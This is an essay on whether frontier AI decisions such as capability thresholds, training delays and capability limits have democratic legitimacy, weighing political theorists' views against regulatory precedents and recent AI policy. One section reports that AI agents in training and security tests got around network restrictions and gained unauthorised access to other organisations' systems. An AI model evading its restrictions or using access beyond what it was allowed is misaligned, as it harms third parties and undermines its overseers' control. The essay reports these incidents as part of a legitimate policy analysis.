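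It is harder to see how people so vague about means could check on the specialists. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a blog critical of Christiano's proposal, he doesn't think voters know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one. Ruth is no better able to tell whether 60 serves her wish for caution. Christiano answers that she can rely on other people's knowledge. A union, a newspaper or a political party can employ someone who understands the tests and has a reason to explain them to people like her. This works best when parties compete over an issue, and they have hardly begun to compete over AI.

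The aims and the means are also difficult to separate. Suppose the testers expect a threshold of 40 to delay useful models by six months, and a threshold of 80 to allow two additional serious attacks a year. They can check both forecasts, but their training doesn't help them decide whether avoiding those attacks is worth a six-month wait. Christiano would leave that question to citizens, since he counts trade-offs between aims as part of choosing the aims. Here, though, 99 per cent of voters have never considered the trade-off, and the legislature made it for them. Legislators can claim voters' authority for passing a cautious law, but not for the degree of caution they chose.

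### Good results and reliable procedures

If the threshold stops dangerous models at a reasonable cost, perhaps nobody should mind that few citizens paid attention. Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy supports this view, provided that courts and elections keep the government working for the common interest.

Legitimacy that relies on results disappears when the results are bad. In Scharpf's own field, *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises. These figures measure perceived legitimacy, and trust can fall for many reasons, but the normative problem is similar. A threshold's results may take years to appear, but developers need to know now whether they have a duty to obey it.

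The philosopher David Estlund avoids this problem by judging the procedure instead of each result. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argued that a law has authority if it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right more often than chance, and does so better than any alternative that all reasonable people could accept. He compared this to a jury trial. A guilty verdict binds the prison governor even when the jury made a mistake, because the trial was a reasonably reliable way of establishing guilt. By the same reasoning, developers should obey the threshold of 60 even if 50 would have been better.

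Estlund argued that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone authority over them. On his view, reliability alone doesn't justify leaving voters out altogether, even though a panel of computer scientists would probably choose a better threshold than the legislature, and certainly a better one than Ruth. Any test of expertise will favour people with particular backgrounds, who may share biases that nobody has noticed, so some citizens could reasonably refuse to be ruled by those who pass it. This is a practical concern for frontier AI, because many of the people who understand the models best have worked for the companies that build them.

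Estlund's standard requires the legislature to choose thresholds better than a coin toss would, but it doesn't require Ruth's attention. Hearings with independent testers would help. If all the evidence came from developers who wanted a threshold of 80, the legislature might do worse than a coin toss, because nearly all its mistakes would be in the same direction.

### Can a few informed voters make up for the rest?

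Some defenders of democracy think an election can be reliable even if almost all voters are ignorant. Suppose a million people choose between two candidates, one of whom favours a better threshold. Two per cent of the voters (20,000 people) know which candidate that is and vote accordingly, while the other 980,000 guess.

If the guessers are as likely to be right as wrong, about 490,000 of them will vote for the better candidate, who wins with roughly 510,000 votes. The guessers' votes roughly cancel out, so the informed 2 per cent decide the election. Chance is very unlikely to change that, because the standard deviation of the number of correct guesses is √(980,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 495, and the better candidate's expected total is 10,000 votes above half, or about 20 standard deviations.

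The result depends heavily on the guesses being unbiased. The better candidate needs 500,000 votes to tie and already has 20,000, so 480,000 of the 980,000 guessers, or 48.98 per cent, must be right. Below that rate the better candidate will probably lose, and at 48.5 per cent a loss is almost certain. An advertisement that changed the minds of about one guesser in a hundred would cancel out the informed votes. If only 1 per cent of voters are informed, as in the threshold case, at least 49.49 per cent of the guessers must be right.

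Real voters who ignore AI vote on prices, health care or party loyalty rather than by tossing a coin, and these may favour either candidate. The candidate with the worse threshold beats the one whom the informed 2 per cent support if he leads by a little over two percentage points among everyone else, for example because they prefer his policy on prices. Few elections are close enough on other issues for 2 per cent of voters to decide them.

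The economist Bryan Caplan made a related criticism in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He compared the economic beliefs of ordinary Americans with those of economists and found that the public tended to differ from economists in the same direction, for example by overestimating the harm done by foreign trade. Errors like these add up across voters rather than cancelling out. Nobody has shown whether the public's errors about AI thresholds are of this kind, and the public pays the subject so little attention that there may be few beliefs to measure.

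A much older result has the same weakness. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, vote sincerely and make up their minds independently, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 per cent for this example, but that figure requires about 30,000 voters. If each voter is right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong. Voters also persuade one another and read the same news, so they are far from independent, and Estlund is among the critics who doubt that the theorem applies to real elections.

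### The power to challenge

Even a reliable legislature could leave citizens at its mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, in which freedom means not being subject to anyone else's uncontrolled will. His standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may never interfere but could at any time, which is why the slave is still unfree. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit divides theories of legitimacy into those based on the benefits a state provides, the merits of its rulers, and whose will the state follows. He argues that only popular control over the state keeps people from being dominated.

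In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that each citizen needs an equal share in controlling the state. On this view, a good threshold is not enough if legislators could just as easily have set a bad one. It would also not be enough for developers to set a strict threshold themselves, since they could relax it whenever they liked. The book's chapter on democratic control partly explains how citizens could get that share, through individual rights to contest decisions, citizens who are ready to resist, and channels of influence that neither lobbyists nor electoral pressures can distort.

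Most of the time, citizens would act more like editors than authors. They wouldn't write the threshold, but any of them could make the legislature reconsider it by going to court, complaining to an ombudsman or organising a protest. A lecture handout, *Democracy what why how* (2025), describes a "tough-luck test" for whether such a system works. People who lose out from a decision should be able to think of it as bad luck rather than the work of a government hostile or indifferent to them.

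Suppose criminals use a model that scored 58, just below the threshold of 60, to empty a small firm's bank account. If the legislature chose that threshold after hearing from small firms and weighing their losses against the benefits of earlier release, the firm's owner can call it bad luck. If a developer's lobbyist chose it because the company's next model would score 58, she has good reason to feel wronged. The same threshold could therefore pass or fail the test, depending on how it was chosen.

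Contestation seems well suited to an inattentive public, because a few alert people can challenge a law on behalf of everyone, but those few won't be a random sample. A developer can keep lawyers working on the threshold for years, while Ruth would first have to learn that it exists. If only developers use the right to challenge, the threshold will tend to move towards 80. Pettit's requirement of an equal share is meant to prevent this, and he relies on campaign groups, journalists and public watchdogs to meet it. A legislature could help by funding a public advocate to bring challenges, or by letting consumer groups sue on the same terms as companies. Without such support, the 1 per cent who care would meet Pettit's requirement only if they happened to be as well organised as the industry.

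### Reasons given in public

A challenge does little good if the legislature can ignore the argument behind it. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that outcomes are legitimate only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on them. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a law can claim legitimacy only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly organised process of discussion and lawmaking. Both start from the idea that a majority must not only win the vote but also offer reasons that people who disagree could accept as reasons.

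Because of the word "could", neither of them requires Ruth to have agreed to the threshold, or even to have heard of it. But if 99 per cent of citizens take no part in the discussion, it is fair to wonder how anyone knows what they would accept. Legislators and lobbyists could easily persuade themselves that every reasonable person would support a threshold that suits them both.

For Habermas, legitimacy depends on whether outsiders can interrupt the routine by which parliaments, agencies and courts handle most matters, largely unnoticed, when something is wrong. He observed that scientists, intellectuals and concerned citizens, rather than governments, had first raised many of the great issues of recent decades, including the nuclear arms race and the risks of genetic engineering. They worked through small groups and specialist journals until newspapers covered the subject and parliaments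 had to respond. In the threshold case, the 1 per cent could raise issues in this way, provided that the legislature has published its reasons and journalists are willing to report objections to them. Scharpf reads Habermas's position as connecting input and output legitimacy, because this kind of discussion gives people grounds to presume that its results are reasonable, even though they may be wrong.

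Other deliberative democrats exempt some decisions from public discussion. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, allows bargaining between interest groups, and even secret operations, as long as using these methods can itself be justified. A legislature could therefore keep the details of a cyberattack test secret so that criminals couldn't learn from them. It would still have to explain to the public why it needed the secrecy, and that reason would not justify hiding how it chose the number 60.

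### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks many deliberative democrats demand too little of self-government. Citizens govern themselves, she argues, only if they can endorse the laws as their own, and they can't do that if others expect them to accept whatever an expert body or a group of randomly chosen citizens decides. She calls this blind deference. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), a later reply to critics, separates political, reflective and informational senses of the term. For example, Ruth relies on other people's drug trials for information every day at work, but she would object if the people who ran them could decide what her hospital must buy without having to answer for it.

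Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that mini-publics don't get around the problem, even though they are made up of ordinary citizens. Suppose 100 citizens chosen by lot spend several weekends studying the threshold and vote 62 to 38 to lower it to 40. They resembled the public when they arrived, but by the end they knew far more than the public and may well have disagreed with it, which was the reason for assembling them. Their resemblance to the public is now a weaker reason for the legislature to follow their advice, and if it follows them because they know more, it could do better by asking specialists. Ruth can't even assume that she would have agreed with the 62, because the other 38 heard the same evidence and came to the opposite view.

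She describes the choice as one between the actual people and a "counterfactual" people who have had time to study the question. In her view, the right to rule belongs to the actual people, even when they are badly informed. A mini-public may advise them, but it would usurp their place if it claimed to speak for them.

Lafont also disputes one of Pettit's proposals. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) argued that the deliberative and democratic parts of deliberative democracy often conflict. For example, when someone who received a light sentence commits a horrific crime, politicians can win votes by demanding harsher sentences for everyone, even if these would do more harm than good. Pettit would let a commission of experts and citizens, kept at a distance from elections, set sentencing policy. Lafont replies that the commission leaves the public just as easy to inflame as before.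 In much of Europe, she says, politicians can't bring back the death penalty because most citizens have considered the question and settled it. She would persuade the public instead, although this takes longer.

Britain's abolition of hanging for murder complicates this argument. Parliament passed the law in 1965, when polls showed that most people wanted to keep hanging. The law survived even though the British Social Attitudes survey did not find support for the death penalty below 50 per cent until 2014. But Members of Parliament debated the death penalty openly many times, and voters knew that Parliament had abolished it. A threshold law passed with little public attention would have neither public agreement nor a history of public debate to protect it. Politicians could overturn it quickly after a serious attack, or after a recession that people blamed on regulation.

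Lafont accepts that citizens may not need an opinion at all on low-stakes technical or administrative matters. Nobody can attend to everything, and if every law needed the considered agreement of every citizen, no law in any large country would be legitimate. She is worried about policies that could harm people's fundamental rights or well-being without their knowledge, and she mentions gene editing and trade agreements. For such policies, she would use mini-publics to identify the choices that the public needs to hear about, so that everyone else can argue about them. Whether a frontier safety threshold belongs with gene editing or with routine administration depends on what is distinctive about AI. If it belongs with gene editing, Lafont would not consider 1 per cent enough.

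### Who decides what the question is?

Before the legislature voted, someone had already limited the choice to 40, 60 and 80. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl included control of the agenda among his criteria for a fully democratic process, meaning that citizens must have the final say over which matters they will decide and how those matters come up. Another criterion, "enlightened understanding", requires that each citizen have adequate and equal opportunities to find out, in the time available, which choice would best serve their interests.

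Dahl requires that citizens have opportunities, and Ruth is free not to use hers. She and her fellow citizens may also delegate a decision, as long as they can take it back. Otherwise, they have given up control over it. The threshold law meets this condition if a later legislature can repeal it in time to make a difference, but not if the law itself or an international agreement prevents this.

His criteria identify faults that a count of interested voters would miss. If the test results are confidential, the 1 per cent who care have no adequate opportunity to understand the choice, and making another 50 per cent care wouldn't help. If developers designed the scoring system and persuaded the committee to consider only thresholds, nobody had a chance to propose stopping the most dangerous models. A halt, which three in ten adults favoured in Quinnipiac's poll, would not have been on this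 legislature's agenda.

An opportunity that almost nobody uses may not be worth much, and Dahl took this worry seriously. He had argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans, despite keeping the right to vote, had left decisions about nuclear strategy to a small group of officials they had never really controlled. He hoped for a critical mass of well-informed people, large and active enough to keep the process honest, without expecting every citizen to study missile strategy. He suggested choosing about 1,000 citizens by lot to study a single issue for perhaps a year and announce their conclusions. He wanted these groups to complement elected legislatures, not replace them, so Lafont's charge of usurpation would not apply.

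### Actual and possible attention

Several of these theorists make legitimacy depend on what citizens could do. Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, explains most clearly how being able to change a policy can amount to controlling it. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank but takes no interest in monetary policy. The autocrat still controls interest rates, as long as the banker would change them if he wanted. Similarly, the people control a policy if the government would adopt whatever they collectively wanted, even if they want nothing in particular now. Ruth and her fellow voters control the threshold if the legislature would lower it to 40 once most of them wanted it to.

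Governor Abbott's pause on data-centre construction in Texas is some evidence that politicians respond this way on AI. But a threshold is harder for voters to see than a building site, and state policies often fail to match majority opinion.

Ingham also describes two cases in which this possibility gives no real control. An autocrat in a coma controls nothing, because he can't form a wish. If an adviser can make an autocrat want whatever the adviser chooses, the adviser is the real ruler. Ingham doubts that political elites have this much power over the public when they have to compete, since voters who follow their party's lead may simply be treating it as useful information. With AI, the danger of such influence may be greater before the parties have taken sides, when most of the information comes from the AI companies.

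A third weakness is that the banker obeys only because he expects the autocrat to find out. Someone has to be watching, even if it isn't the autocrat. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made this point about Congress in 1984. They compared regular inspections of government agencies to police patrols, and arrangements that let citizens and interest groups raise complaints to fire alarms. Congress mostly relied on alarms, which took less effort and helped it decide where to look. Voters who ignore the threshold can also rely on alarms if the 1 per cent includes people who would raise them against either side and newspapers would report them.

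The theories therefore differ both in whose attention they require and in what other citizens must be able to do:

| Source of legitimacy | Who must actually pay attention | What other citizens must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at elections | No voter | Vote the legislators out |
| Anticipating voters' objections | Legislators | Trace harm to a legislator's vote |
| Citizens choosing the aims | Citizens, to aims and trade-offs | Tell whether legislators pursue those aims |
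| Good results | No voter | Nothing |
| A reliable procedure | Enough informed people to do better than chance | Take part |
| The power to challenge | A watchful minority | Challenge the law on equal terms |
| Public reasons | People who debate the law | Join the debate and reopen it |
| Endorsement by the actual people | Citizens generally, when stakes are high | Contest the law and demand reasons for it |
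| Agenda control and understanding | A well-informed critical mass | Learn about the issue and take back the decision |

Only Christiano and Lafont require that many citizens actually pay attention. Christiano requires them to attend to aims and the trade-offs between them, so Ruth would have to decide how much delay she would accept for how much safety, but could leave the number to others. Lafont requires them to attend to the decision itself, but only when the public has a great deal to lose. For Schumpeter, Mansbridge, Pettit, Habermas, Cohen and Dahl, it is enough that citizens could pay attention and that doing so would have some effect. Estlund requires only enough attention to make the procedure reliable. An argument based only on results doesn't even require that citizens be able to pay attention.

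For most of these theorists, then, the 1 per cent figure does not make the threshold law illegitimate. To judge its legitimacy, they would need to know whether Ruth could find the test results if she looked for them, whether anyone without a financial interest was already looking, and whether the legislature could still change the threshold after hearing from them.

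## Do frontier AI decisions need more public authorisation than other technical decisions?

Anyone who wants to leave frontier AI to specialists can ask why a decision about a model should need more public involvement than one about interest rates or a new heart drug. Few British voters could name the nine people who set the Bank of England's interest rate, although their decisions affect what millions of households pay for their mortgages. Drug regulators and aviation authorities attract just as little attention between scandals.

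### What makes other experts' decisions acceptable

The Bank of England's power over interest rates comes from an Act of Parliament passed in 1998. The Chancellor, an elected politician, sets the inflation target of 2 per cent, and the Bank decides how to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take control of interest rates, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it.

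Homeowners have no useful way to appeal against an interest rate, but a drug company can ask for a hearing and then go to court if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects its drug. The law tells the FDA to judge whether a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use.

Between them, these arrangements have five features that make public inattention easier to accept: a legal mandate, a narrow goal, a duty to report, a means of appeal, and elected politicians who can take the power back. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, added that legislators should delegate only when society's aims are fairly settled, and should not leave officials to make major choices between values.

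None of this guarantees good decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But the agency's powers came from Congress, so Congress could investigate and rewrite the certification rules, as it did in 2020.

### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what its developers intend, and was not responding to any incident.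 StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where the passage first appeared, also sets out five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and limits on the speed of development.

The passage begins "We recently decided", and "we" means the company. Under the structure Anthropic described in 2023, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its board, and the board could presumably overrule Amodei. No law required Anthropic to ask a public body about the delay. But companies postpone products all the time, and hardly anyone thinks voters should have to approve. The case for requiring authorisation is much stronger for the decision to begin training in January, and Anthropic doesn't need permission for that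 either.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but society does not yet have a way to do so.

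OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. An agreed measure would be useful, just as the inflation rate is useful to the Bank. But the Bank doesn't choose its own inflation target, and measuring perplexity wouldn't settle how much capability is too much.

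| Feature | US drug approval | Anthropic's delay | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in law | Yes | None | None |
| Narrow goal | Safe and effective for a stated use | Better security and alignment, as Anthropic judges them | Human control, with no first limit |
| Duty to report | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs | No duty to report on the delay | None specified |
| Appeal | Hearing, then court | None for outsiders | None specified |
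| Who can take the power back | Congress | The board, or legislators through a new law | Each company can ignore the proposal |

Public authorities do have some role. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict the sale of a dangerous model in Europe. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. But these measures all leave the decision to begin training with the company.

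The voluntary accord that President Trump announced in September 2026 did not change that. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. An elected president's signature gives the accord some public backing, but he can't use it to penalise a company that breaks its commitments.

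### Private companies and public permission

Private companies also develop nearly all new drugs, so private ownership alone doesn't set AI apart. The difference is that a public agency oversees drug companies. Before a company first tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must submit its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, can read the FDA's review of a drug she dispenses and report a bad reaction to an agency with power over the manufacturer. If the chatbot she uses at work gets a dosage wrong, she will probably report the error to the company that made the chatbot.

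Events in 2026 weakened an argument developers might make, that pretraining is more like laboratory research than a drug trial because nobody outside the company has to use the result. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Anthropic found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. These organisations had not agreed to take part in the research.

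Some legal scholars think AI developers' private power needs public authority behind it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points out that developers' rules for their models determine what people around the world can say and do with those models. It therefore calls for binding public law and for ways for the people affected to contest the rules. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, adds that publishing such rules makes them transparent but doesn't authorise them. Abiri calls the problem a "political community deficit", because no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles.

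*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a more favourable view of private bodies. It proposes that government license private organisations to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The paper also notes that companies may need an intermediary to share safety information, because sharing it directly may break antitrust law. OpenAI's proposal could meet a similar obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to limit their products' capabilities might need the government's approval. Officials would then have to take responsibility for the agreement.

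Voluntary outside checks are the hardest part of private governance to assess. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Karpf expects evaluators paid much less than Anthropic's staff to start applying for jobs at the company, and those paid similarly to depend on the company's funders.

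Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became binding only later. They examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all had begun as a single rule adopted by one party. Anthropic's commitment could therefore be the start of a binding system, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps to other companies. But Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that a voluntary code could instead remove the pressure for a law. Until there is a law, a company can withdraw the access it has granted.

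### Decisions that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall a powerful model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule. Suppose releasing a new model has a 95 per cent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 10, and a 5 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100. The expected value of releasing it immediately is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so release looks worthwhile.

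Now suppose that six months of testing would show for certain whether the model was safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits to 9. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, since the developer would not release the model if it proved dangerous. Waiting is much better, even though immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

The answer changes if the company keeps the weights on its own computers and can switch the model off before the harm exceeds 10. Immediate release is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, slightly more than waiting. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to find out more before acting, but it is not in itself a reason to hold a vote, because an expert agency could do the same calculation.

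It becomes a reason for public authority when the company doesn't bear all of the harm. If the company gained all the benefits but suffered only a tenth of the harm, it would count a loss of 10 rather than 100. It would then value immediate release at 9 and waiting at 8.55, so it would release the model at once. Lawsuits can make companies bear more of the harm, and Mowshowitz supports Amodei's view that new AI laws should leave existing liability in place (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Both also think liability is not enough, and a court can't recover more in damages than a company owns.

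Voting politicians out, the remedy Schumpeter relied on, comes too late when a decision is irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over such a decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent it. A drug can also cause permanent injury, and a recession can ruin a career. But regulators can usually limit how many people receive a new drug until they know more about it, whereas nobody can limit how people use a model's weights once they have been downloaded.

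The six-week delay is at the other extreme, because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. But a pause can have irreversible effects too. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and some people might die because of a long delay in medical research. A law that let officials extend a pause indefinitely would therefore also need public authorisation.

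### People abroad and in the future

Even if every American voter approved a training run, people in Kenya would have had no say in it. The same problem arises with central banks, as Scharpf's German example showed, but other countries often have some protection from foreign regulators' mistakes. For example, China grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, two days before the United States did. A government can similarly ban an AI company's service, but it can do little to stop criminals abroad from using a model to attack its hospitals.

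In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that global AI governance must meet at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, even if its outcomes are good. They conclude that much of it falls short. In an earlier article, they argued that technology companies may improve transparency and accountability but lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. OpenAI's proposal illustrates this distinction, because companies could publish their perplexity scores and obey the agreed limits without anyone having authorised them to choose those limits for the world.

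Giving the decision to one government only partly solves the problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that under a national project, one country would also be making large decisions for all of humanity. An international body might do better. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have called for one that could slow frontier development if needed. But most voters would have even less influence over such a body than over their own legislature, and its members would probably include governments that don't answer to their own citizens.

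People who are not yet born can't authorise the decisions that affect them. This problem is older than AI, since it also arises with climate policy and nuclear waste. Present institutions can at most appoint people to speak for future generations and avoid closing off their choices. Neither step requires more voters to follow AI, and a public that followed it closely could still neglect foreigners and future people.

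### What outsiders can find out

Central banks meet in private, but they publish minutes and forecasts, and anyone can compare their record with the inflation target. AI companies keep much of what they know about their models private. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Voters can hardly be blamed for ignoring a danger that the company had not recognised.

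In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions to the whole community, as well as to the individuals affected.

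Lazar is mainly concerned with computer systems that govern people, such as those that decide what appears on a social media platform, but the same requirement can apply to the people who train the models. Applied to Anthropic's delay, it would require the company to explain the higher standard of security and alignment well enough for an outside specialist to judge in January whether the company had met it. Anthropic could reasonably withhold from the public any details that would help someone steal the weights, provided an independent inspector could see them.

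### Is more participation the remedy?

None of this implies that the public should take part in more AI decisions, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against it in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that calls for wider participation rest on a weak claim that AI needs this kind of legitimation, and that participation would duplicate existing institutions. It would also take a great deal of time and money, which could produce injustice because some people can take part more easily than others. Participants might also overlook moral problems that mattered less to them. He doubts, too, that participation is the right response to the injustices that prompt calls for it.

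Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This approach gives a good reason not to ask every citizen to assess technical measures such as perplexity scores. His objection about duplication is less convincing for frontier training, because no existing public body is responsible for deciding whether a training run may go ahead. A new regulator would do this without requiring mass participation, and his proposal supports making that regulator accountable.

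Part of the dispute comes from the word "democratising". In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading its profits, and giving more people influence over its governance. These aims can conflict. When a company releases a model's weights, many more people can use and develop the model, but the company has made an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. Seger and colleagues suggest that a democratic process might well choose to restrict access.

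Once those meanings are separated, Himmelreich is closer to his opponents than his title suggests. He can oppose wide participation in designing models while accepting that public officials should be able to stop a dangerous one. Abiri goes further and proposes "Public Constitutional AI", in which citizens would help draft the principles that govern training. The case for involving citizens is strongest where the principles require a choice between values, and Tucker would not leave such choices to officials either.

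### Is there time to ask?

All of this takes time, and AI companies say there is little of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI also argued in September that policy must keep pace with AI, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

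The urgency argument has force because waiting for the public to take an interest leaves the decisions with the companies, an arrangement voters never authorised either. The wait could also be very long, since the environment ranked near the bottom of Americans' priorities for two decades. If legislators had to wait until AI overtook the cost of living as a public concern, they might never regulate it, even though most people say they want regulation.

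But governments have often used urgency to do things the public had not agreed to. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later used one of its provisions to secretly collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the provision had never authorised the programme. Congress had given the provision an expiry date but repeatedly extended it.

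AI might produce one such emergency after another. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes an urgent effort to fix software flaws that frontier models had discovered. Ball expects other urgent problems to follow and overlap, and predicts that much AI policy will emerge from them. If so, a promise to consult the public once things are calmer may be worth very little.

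The companies that cite urgency also help create it. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company's progress accelerates the whole field, though he argues that its example on safety makes up for this. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning about the pace. Company leaders have also changed their views of what is possible. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require global surveillance. Three years later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on it and said they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Both positions may have been sincere, but a legislature that had accepted the first as a reason not to act would have had to reconsider.

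Legislators can decide in advance how to handle emergencies. In 2004 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise medical products quickly in an emergency, and in December 2020 the agency used this power to authorise Pfizer's Covid vaccine three weeks after the company applied. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to invent a rule during a panic.

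An elected city council has also regulated a new technology within months. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to do such work, imposed its own moratorium. It appointed a board of residents, none of whom did this kind of research, to study the risks. The board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council passed a law to that effect in February 1977, about seven months after the moratorium began.

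A similar law for frontier AI could require a company to notify a regulator 30 days before a large training run. The regulator could halt the run for 60 days if it published its reasons, and the company could appeal. A longer halt would need a vote in the legislature. Anthropic would have to give a few weeks' notice, but its January run would then start with permission from a body that voters could influence through their representatives.

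## What have elections, legislatures, ballot measures and consultations decided?

No American legislature has given a regulator the power to halt a training run. California's legislature came closest in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047. A developer that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of helping someone cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

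### California and New York

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represented the city in Congress. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Both sides had polls in their favour. In late August the AI Policy Institute found 70 per cent of Californians in favour and 13 per cent against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against, after telling respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Newsom mentioned neither result in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky.

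Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. Large developers must publish their safety policies and normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, which can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't require audits or forbid a developer to release a dangerous model.

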